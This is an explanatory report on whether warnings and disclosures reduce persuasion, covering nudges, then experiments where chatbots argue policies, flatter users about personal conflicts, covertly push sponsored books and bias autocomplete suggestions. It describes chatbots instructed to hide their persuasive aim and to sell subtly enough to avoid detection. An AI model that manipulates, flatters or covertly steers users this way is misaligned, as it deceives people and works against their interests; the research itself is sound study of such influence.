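It is unclear how often disclosure backfires outside the laboratory. Other experiments have found that it helps, and their defenders argue that feedback, penalties and professional norms restrain real advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who takes money from a drug company, by contrast, usually believes in the drug. Many patients accept that such payments influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that they influence their own doctor.

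Laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors have had mixed results too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research showing that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both generic and branded drugs, so the law may have discouraged some useful prescribing as well as the kind that companies pay for. The federal law of 2012 hardly changed average payments but concentrated them on fewer doctors. These laws influence doctors by exposing them to the public, whereas telling a patient in the consulting room relies on her to adjust how she weighs the advice.

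### Nudges that survive disclosure

A *nudge* steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options or changing what they cost. The best-known kind is a *default*, the option people get unless they choose another. For example, the bank would be setting a default if it ticked its own fund in advance on its online form. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for something people can undo with a click.

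Critics have long argued that nudges are manipulative because they work without people's knowledge. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether one kind of nudge, a default option, still works when people are told about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. Some received a form whose default favoured prolonging life, and others received one whose default favoured comfort. Some participants were told about the default before they chose, while others were told afterwards and could then revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people in both cases.

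Since nobody's medical care depended on these forms, participants might not have bothered to resist. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns et al., 2018) tested a default with real money. Participants in a laboratory could donate part of their payment to climate protection, and they gave more when a donation was pre-selected. Telling them that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference. A single experiment can miss a modest reduction in the default's effect, but this one would probably have shown if most of the effect had disappeared.

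A warning can reduce the effect of a speech but have little effect on a default, such as a pre-ticked box. Wood and Quinn's results suggest why. Warned people resist a speech by arguing with it, and a default gives them nothing to argue with. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort, and partly because people read them as recommendations or come to see them as what they already have. Someone who knows all this still has to decide how much to donate, and the default is still the only amount on the screen.

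*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) found that disclosure did not weaken a default's influence, but asking people to state their own preferences did. People who have stated what they want can compare the default with it. The thoughts people listed in the forewarning experiments may have worked in a similar way, and so may the unbiased advice that Cain and colleagues provided alongside the biased advice.

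A hospital that wants more patients to consider comfort care can tell them about the default and still have it work, which counters the objection that the nudge depends on secrecy. Patients may have heard the explanation, thought it reasonable and gone along with it. But the same result is a failure for a tool that relies on disclosure to protect people from a harmful default, because people read the disclosure and still choose what they would have chosen without it.

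Much of what Dana's chatbot does is more like a default than a speech. It discusses only one fund, and a notice about the bank's aim doesn't give her another to compare it with. She might do better to write down before the chat that she wants low charges and the freedom to withdraw her money, and then check the bank's fund against those criteria.

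## Does telling people what a chatbot wants weaken its influence?

The older experiments used speeches, advertisements and human advisers, so they can only suggest how a notice would affect a chatbot's influence. Researchers have since tested notices on AI-written messages and live chatbots. In the most direct test, telling people that they were talking to an AI made no difference, but also telling them what the AI was trying to do halved its influence. Other experiments make it less clear why the fuller notice worked and when it would work again.

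### One chatbot, three notices

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 UK adults for their opinions on one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax rate. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was instructed to lead with facts and research that the person was unlikely to know. If the person already agreed with the policy, it was to try to strengthen that agreement.

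The groups differed only in the notices they saw. The control group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat then repeated the message.

The third group saw the same card with three additions. A highlighted box told them that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would not admit to any of this during the chat. Below the box were the instructions themselves and a note that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. This group's banners also mentioned the chatbot's aim.

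The server running the chatbot had no record of which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. Everyone gave their first rating before seeing a notice, so if reading it led someone to agree before the conversation began, that change would have counted as part of the belief shift.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
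| Knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The full notice removed half of the chatbot's influence. Adjusted for people's starting opinions, the estimated reduction was 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

The AI label had no measurable effect. Because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an *equivalence test*. They decided in advance that an effect smaller than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, then checked whether their data ruled out anything larger. The adjusted difference between the label group and the control group was less than 0.1 points, and the 90% confidence interval ran from about 2 points less persuasion to 2 points more, well within that limit. The label probably removed at most about a sixth of the chatbot's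 influence.

### What the full notice changed

People who saw the full notice were more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had been trying to influence them and that they could tell which strategies it was using. On a seven-point scale of this awareness, called persuasion knowledge, they scored 0.7 points higher than the group that saw only the AI label. They also scored 0.5 points higher on self-reported counterarguing, which means looking for flaws in the chatbot's messages and thinking of information that contradicted them.

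The chat transcripts support these reports. About twice as many people in the third group typed phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" before they reached the final questionnaire. They also stayed in the chat slightly longer than the control group, so the notice didn't work by making them leave early. They rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier. This fits Wood and Quinn's view that warnings work mainly by making people think, and less by annoying them.

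However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after they measured opinions, so they can't show that it caused the resistance. People who had kept their opinion might have concluded afterwards that they had argued back. As with any warning, some participants may also have left their sliders where they were.

The control group, which saw no notice, had an average persuasion knowledge score of about 4.6, where 4 is neutral, so many of its members had recognised the attempt to persuade them by the end of the chat. The full notice may have helped partly by telling people about it at the start, while they could still argue.

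People who saw the notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more supportive of penalising organisations that use them, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label had neither effect. Campaigns therefore have reason not to disclose their instructions voluntarily, because doing so halves their persuasive effect and damages their reputation.

### Why the AI label made no difference

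The simplest explanation is that the label told people something they already knew. Almost everyone in the control group could say afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them remembered seeing an AI label that wasn't there. People did notice the real label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it.

A label can fail even when it tells people something new. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

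Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought the author was an AI, compared with 95% of those who saw the AI label. Yet the label made almost no difference to persuasion. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The confidence interval is consistent with the label having removed up to about 18% of the effect.

However, the label described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy. Readers may have trusted an AI less but an expert more, and these reactions could have cancelled out. A label that didn't mention expertise might weaken the argument's influence more. Still, the result suggests that knowing what produced an argument gives people little reason to reject it, and that they also need some reason to think it is slanted.

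*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people know it is an AI. The 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and a chatbot argued against it. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and the supposed expert. About a fifth of the people in the expert group suspected an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result.

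A similar experiment found the opposite. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 people with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine to discuss a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a student, journalist or trainee social worker. In both cases, the chatbot had the same instructions, which told it to write in a human-like tone. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

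This gap may be exaggerated, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible participants in the human group. They suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or had become warier of it since Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

The two experiments on conspiracy theories compared an honest label with a lie about who was talking, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label with no label in a chat that was obviously with an AI. An AI label might therefore protect someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, for example in a text message from a supposed volunteer, but it would not help Dana, who knowingly opened her bank's chatbot.

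Labels also seem to work better on pictures than on arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the evidence. An argument for cheaper imported medicines doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

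### Do people need to know the chatbot's particular aim?

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, give a reason to doubt that the specific aim made the difference in the UK experiment. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that usually argued against their existing view. Before the chat, some read a general warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

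In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus a statement that this particular AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the question they were about to discuss. The general warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 3.2 points and the fuller one by 3.5, a difference that was far from statistically significant. Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change by 48%, or 46% if they count only the general one. These figures are close to the UK result, although nobody in the general-warning group had been told which way the chatbot was instructed to push them.

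The second experiment could have missed a modest benefit from naming the aim, since each of its estimates was uncertain by more than 3 points in either direction. The percentages are also only approximate, because people who start with strong opinions tend to give milder ratings the second time they answer, even if nobody argues with them. The chatbot argued against most people's starting views, so this drift would have looked like persuasion in every group. If that happened, the warnings removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

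The general warning and the UK notice both tell people that an AI may be arguing for one side, which an AI label does not. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a similar warning, telling people that a chatbot is politically biased, also makes it less persuasive.

This matters because a general warning doesn't require anyone to know the chatbot's instructions. A phone maker or a consumer group could show it to Dana without asking her bank for anything. But it would appear just as readily above a chatbot that was giving honest advice. A notice about a specific aim can single out the chatbots that have one, if their operators are truthful. In these experiments, the chatbot started arguing with warned participants straight away, but someone who has already seen the same warning above a hundred harmless chats may take less notice of it.

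### When the chatbot is correcting a false belief

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that warning people about a chatbot's aim had little or no effect on how much it persuaded them. US participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 gave them evidence against it over three rounds. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers told another group of 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not reliably different from the drop in the standard version.

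The warning was a single sentence, and the next sentence described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", so people could have wondered which to believe. The group was also small. The best estimate is that 84% of the effect remained in the warned group, but the plausible range runs from 49% to 125%. A reduction as large as the one in the UK experiment is therefore just about possible, though Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that at least half of the effect remained.

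Other versions of the chatbot show that its influence depended on evidence and reasoning. When the researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them, it reduced belief in their conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, so the intent to persuade seems to have added nothing. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

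Disclosure can weaken mostly factual arguments as well as empty rhetoric. In the UK experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice halved their chatbot's influence, even though an automated procedure rated 95.7% of the 12,681 factual claims they checked as accurate.

The topics may explain the difference better. Someone can choose true facts that all favour a flat tax and leave out true facts against it, so people have good reason to discount a chatbot's case when they learn it has a side. It is harder to mislead people this way about whether astronauts landed on the Moon, because the evidence overwhelmingly favours one answer. The participants may also have expected an AI to dispute a theory they had just described to it, and so learned little from the warning. But the UK notice was also much longer, stayed on screen and revealed that the chatbot was hiding its aim. No experiment has used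 the same notice on both kinds of topic.

Dana's case is more like the policy chats, since each fact about inflation can be true and the advice can still be bad because it leaves out the fee.

### How far the UK result would carry over

The UK notice disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, and displayed the chatbot's instructions as proof. The experiment doesn't show which of these caused the notice's effect. Orchinik and Rand's result counts against disclosure of the aim, though that seems an obvious candidate. Perhaps people reacted most to learning that the chatbot would hide something from them. If so, the same notice would be less effective against a chatbot that was open about its aim, though users would also need it less.

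Choosing persuadable policies inflates the 12.6-point figure more than it inflates the benefit of disclosure. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr split the policies into two halves, the notice reduced the shift by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half and by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half. It reduced the shift on all 60 policies, although their method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes the results look more uniform.

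Participants probably paid the notice more attention than ordinary users would, because they were in a study, had to wait ten seconds, and saw it only once. Even so, 21% failed to recall the information about the chatbot's aim. If the notice helped only those who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. In ordinary use, fewer people would probably remember it, so the average benefit would be smaller. But participants had to complete at least two rounds of the chat, so the experiment couldn't measure the protection a real user would get by closing the window after reading that the chatbot was trying to change her opinion.

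The largest assumption is that the operator tells the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wrote the chatbot's instructions, so they could print them on the card. But Dana's bank could publish a harmless version, such as "help customers explore their options", while the chatbot followed the real one. That might be worse than no notice, since it would give Dana a specific reason to trust the chatbot. The researchers conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

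### The half that survived

People who knew that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and in which direction, still moved 6.3 points towards its position. For a rough comparison, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had human persuaders argue for UK policies in text chats in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Ordinary crowd workers moved people 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points more. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and earned bonuses for success.

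The comparison is inexact because the policies differed and the UK notice experiment had no group that chatted about something unrelated, so some of its 6.3 points may have come from thinking about the policy and answering twice. But a chatbot that has lost half its influence still seems roughly as persuasive as a capable human whose audience has received no warning.

Some of the influence that remained after the notice may be welcome, because people who learned something true about a policy had a reason to change their minds, whoever was behind the chatbot. The notice may also have led some people to reject good arguments because of their source. The experiment can't separate these effects because it had no comparison chatbot that made a false or badly incomplete case.

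## Why have many warnings about AI left its influence intact?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice halved a chatbot's influence, but most other warnings about AI have had much less effect. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published experiments on warnings about flattering chatbots, biased writing assistants, sponsored recommendations and advertisements matched to people's personalities. Some of these warnings made people trust the AI less or notice its bias more often, yet the AI still influenced them almost as much as people who saw no warning.

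Several of the experiments could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. The experiments also tested very different warnings, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover them all.

### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives, such as one over excluding a friend or getting involved in someone else's business. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and to suggest an action, such as apologising, only if the person asked about it. Sycophantic chatbots like this one make people less willing to repair such conflicts, according to earlier experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions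 and Promotes Dependence*.

All participants talked to the same chatbot for eight turns, but the banner above the chat differed by group. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group's banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about the harm such validation does to relationships and well-being.

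After the chat, participants rated the chatbot. They also rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two groups that saw a flattery warning differed from the group that saw no banner.

| | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
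| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the results in the first four rows are statistically significant. The plain AI label had no significant effect on any measured outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without changing its influence on them, and that labels could therefore give a false sense of protection.

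The results support a more cautious conclusion. All the effects are small, and the warnings reduced people's belief that they had been in the right by nearly as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity. Only one of those reductions was statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues had also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The shorter flattery warning didn't meet that standard, because the data were consistent with an improvement of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they had been in the right and 0.17 in their willingness to repair the conflict. The longer warning could be called ineffective for willingness to repair the conflict, but not for the belief about being in the right.

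We also can't work out what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed, because the experiment had no group that used an ordinary chatbot and participants didn't rate their own behaviour before the chat. A reduction of 0.08 would be substantial if the flattery had raised people's confidence by 0.2, but trivial if the increase had been 1.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from politics. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

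One possible reason is that warnings appeal to people's reasoning, while flattery works on their feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and none of the labels significantly reduced those feelings. They also cite research showing that human flattery can keep influencing people who recognise that it is insincere.

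That fits the explanation but doesn't test it. The chatbot gave people both sympathy and reasons to think they had behaved well, and the reasons may account for much of its influence. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change how validated people feel while keeping the chatbot's arguments the same.

### Would a more specific warning work better?

A banner above a whole conversation doesn't show users which parts to distrust. It seems reasonable to expect a warning on the specific item meant to influence them to work better. Two sets of experiments tested this, one with sponsored books and one with political advertisements.

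In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books people saw and designated them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. Others asked a chatbot, which showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

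One chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly without revealing that it was sponsored. A third pushed just as hard, but participants learned beforehand that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. The last had instructions to push subtly enough that nobody would notice.

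| How participants encountered sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot, strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot, strong persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% |

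The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Compared with the neutral chatbot, strong persuasion added about 34 points, and the warning and labels removed roughly 17% of that increase. The data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the chatbot's influence to a reduction of more than a third. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and unlabelled versions in separate studies a few weeks apart, so differences in who signed up could have affected the comparison.

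Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced sponsored choices more than telling customers about the persuasion did. Given that instruction, the chatbot toned down its sales pitch to avoid suspicion, which made the pitch less persuasive but harder to detect.

The labels nearly doubled the share of people who reported noticing bias, but even with the warning and the labels, 60% reported none. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked whether people had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, and some may not have thought of openly labelled advertising as biased.

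The label also didn't disclose much of what the chatbot was doing. The chatbot praised sponsored books and, in the labelled version, wrote an average of 64 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It also attached cautions to the other books or described them flatly, giving no reason to read them. The cautions and flat descriptions predicted a sponsored choice better than any kind of praise did, but the chatbot chose its own tactics, so we can't be sure that they caused the choices. A "Sponsored" label beside one book gives a reader no indication that the other four might be better than they sound. Sometimes the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

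After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. About 38% kept the book, whether or not they had seen labels. The researchers then explained the experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, compared with a non-significant 1.2 points among people who had used the search engine. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

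Even so, only about one in six of the people who had kept a book after hearing the chatbot's sales pitch gave it up for the dollar. This is a weak test of regret, because they couldn't swap it for another book, and someone who regretted her choice might still have preferred the book to a dollar.

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) put a warning over political advertisements. They recruited people who scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and used a language model to find real Facebook advertisements that suited each group. Participants read the text of 15 advertisements. Five did not match their personality, five did, and five matched but had a pop-up warning that stayed on screen until they closed it.

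In the second and third studies, the pop-up told people that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of psychological microtargeting. The instructions explained microtargeting and told participants that a browser extension had compared the advertisement with their answers to a personality test.

Participants rated how persuasive they found each advertisement on a five-point scale. In all three studies, they rated tailored advertisements higher than the others, and the pop-up made little difference.

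| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Advantage of tailored advertisements | 0.215 points | 0.149 points | 0.171 points |
| Reduction with the pop-up | 0.026 points | 0.033 points | 0.063 points |
| Share of the advantage removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

The reduction was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and narrowly. Carrella and colleagues used equivalence tests to argue that the pop-up had no practical effect in any of the studies. But the tests used a threshold of 0.126 points, below which any change counted as negligible. The whole advantage of tailoring was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a pop-up could have removed more than half of it and still have counted as having no practical effect. On average, the pop-ups removed just under a quarter of the advantage, although that estimate is very uncertain.

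The researchers measured how persuasive the advertisements seemed, using items such as "Overall, I like this ad," but not whether anyone's political opinions changed. A person can think an advertisement is well written without being persuaded by it. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that the pop-up may have sounded like a recommendation, because people might expect to like an advertisement written to appeal to them.

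These results make it hard to blame the failures on warnings being too general. The "Sponsored" label identified the book and the commercial interest behind it, and the pop-up covered the advertisement it described. Orchinik and Rand also found no clear benefit from adding a chatbot's specific instructions to a general warning.

Whether a warning gives people a reason to doubt a message may matter more than how precisely it identifies the message. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, some Americans learned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party before the chatbot challenged their views on economic policy. They therefore had a reason to think its arguments were slanted against their side. A warning that an advertisement suits someone's personality doesn't give them a reason to think the advertisement is wrong.

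### Influence that doesn't feel like persuasion

AI can also influence people while they are writing down their own views. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. As some of them typed, an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side suggested ways to continue.

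People who saw the biased suggestions moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That corresponds to about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the effect of the political chatbot in the UK experiment when people saw no notice. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that the suggestions had influenced them.

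The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

People may have trouble resisting these suggestions because they make the AI's case themselves. Something similar but stronger happened to Bem and McConnell's essay writers. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman said of an earlier study, "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded." A user who has just written that the death penalty should be illegal may see the sentence as her own opinion, even if the AI supplied half of it.

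Part of this explanation has been tested. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. An early version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also found that the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain their influence. Receiving them while writing seems to have mattered too.

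But Scientific American reports that opinions also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, so adopting the AI's words can't be the whole explanation. These people still had to read the suggestions to reject them, and may have absorbed or paraphrased an argument.

The comparison with ready-made arguments shows why the suggestions were persuasive, but not why the warnings failed. To test that directly, researchers could give the same warning to people who read the arguments and to people who received them as suggestions while writing. If the warning protected only the readers, that would be good evidence that people find it harder to discount something they helped write.

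### When people can check the answer

A warning can also fail because it doesn't give people a way to correct for the problem. Someone who reads that a chatbot may agree with her even when she is wrong still has to decide whether she is wrong this time. She could lower her confidence, but the warning doesn't specify by how much.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on a task in which people could check the AI's advice themselves. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. The diagnosis depended only on whether most cells were dark or light, and participants had to show in a practice round that they could apply this rule.

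Participants then classified 60 samples with advice from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 60. Afterwards, they classified another 25 samples without the AI. If they kept making the AI's mistake, they had acquired its bias.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", a second read that 80% were correct, and a third received no information about accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

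| | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

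The first two experiments are the most encouraging in this group. The general warning in Experiment 2 reduced errors by more than 40% while the AI was on, and by about half after the researchers switched it off. In Experiment 1, students could look at the cells and see when to disagree with the AI. Those who learned about its error rate did as well as the others on samples where its advice was correct, so they hadn't simply started ignoring it.

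But Experiment 3 repeated the general warning with different participants, and it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants got 32% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. Once the AI was off, the warned group did better than the unwarned group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Vicente and Matute still think the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. That is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

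Being able to check the advice may help people use a warning, but it isn't enough. In Experiment 3, more than 80% of participants in both AI groups reported spotting errors in the AI's advice. On average, those who did estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They knew roughly how unreliable the AI was and had the answer in front of them, but they still got about a third of the misleading samples wrong.

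This experiment is a clearer example of people noticing a problem with an AI without resisting it than the flattery experiment, in which both effects were small. But the participants weren't doctors, no patient would suffer from their mistakes, and someone clicking through 60 pictures of coloured dots might follow the AI just to finish.

Most chatbot users are in a worse position, because they can't check the answer by looking at it. A reader would have to read the four neglected books to know whether they are better than their descriptions, and Dana can't tell from the chat whether another fund would cost less. In experiments with human advisers, an unbiased second opinion helped people discount biased advice, but none of these AI studies compared the same warning with and without a second opinion.

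### Taking a warning personally

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may have believed the flattery warning but exempted themselves from it. The third-person effect makes this plausible, and the warning's wording made it easy for people to exempt themselves. A participant could agree that the chatbot validates people who are wrong and still think that she had been right to leave her sister off the guest list, and some participants presumably had been right.

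None of these experiments asked people whether they thought the warning applied less to them than to others, so this explanation is untested for AI warnings. Carrella and colleagues' pop-up was personal in that it told participants the advertisement matched their own test answers. But it told them only that someone had tried to appeal to them, and they could easily have believed that the attempt hadn't worked.

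The best reason to take the explanation seriously comes from Sagarin and colleagues' advertising experiments, where showing students they had been fooled worked much better than telling them they were vulnerable. None of the warnings in this group tried to show people they had been fooled. A tool could do that by letting a chatbot flatter the user about an obviously bad decision, then pointing out that the chatbot would have praised the opposite decision just as warmly.

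Warnings could also make people overconfident. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label may give users a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice. Someone who knows a chatbot flatters people may assume she will notice when it does. Their experiment didn't measure this, and its results show no sign that the labels increased the chatbot's influence.

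### Nothing to argue against

The warnings that worked best usually came before an argument that people could resist, as in the UK experiment, Orchinik and Rand's experiments and the older research on forewarning.

A flattering chatbot takes the user's side, so a warned user would have to argue against herself to resist it. That is hard, especially soon after a quarrel. People choosing a book hadn't yet decided what they wanted, so they had no position to defend. People writing with autocomplete may have had a position, but the AI presented its arguments as possible endings to their own sentences.

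This explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that the failed warnings were too vague, but the experiments differed in many other ways. For example, the UK notice was long and hard to skip, while the flattery warning was a short banner that people could ignore. Costello and colleagues' experiment is also an exception, because people had a conspiracy theory to defend and a warning still made little difference.

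Warnings may fail because users have no opposing argument to weigh against the chatbot's. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot agrees with them and to people whose chatbot disagrees. If this explanation is right, the warning should help the second group more.

In that case, changing the chatbot might be a better remedy for flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that it present several perspectives, or ask what happened before taking the user's side. Someone who has fallen out with her sister over a guest list would then have to consider how the list looked to her sister, who wasn't on it.

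## How can software detect influence while a conversation is going on?

A general warning can appear above every chat because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. Flagging a particular reply is harder because software has to decide whether that reply deserves a flag. The software could look for manipulative tactics in the text, predict how far the user's opinion will move, measure what happens inside the model that writes the replies, or ask the user. These methods need different information, some of which only the chatbot's operator can access.

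### Finding tactics in the text

The most obvious method is to give a language model a list of tactics and ask whether each reply contains one. Shen and colleagues drew up a list of 17 tactics as part of PUPPET, which includes a classification of manipulation and a set of 1,035 conversations they collected. Some tactics work on emotions through fear, guilt or flattery, for example. Others exploit attention, such as through scarcity or a small first commitment, and others use appeals to popularity or authority to exploit the wish to fit in. PUPPET also includes five hidden incentives that a tactic might serve: making users dependent on the AI, putting productivity before well-being, extracting personal data, selling something, and steering what people believe about an issue.

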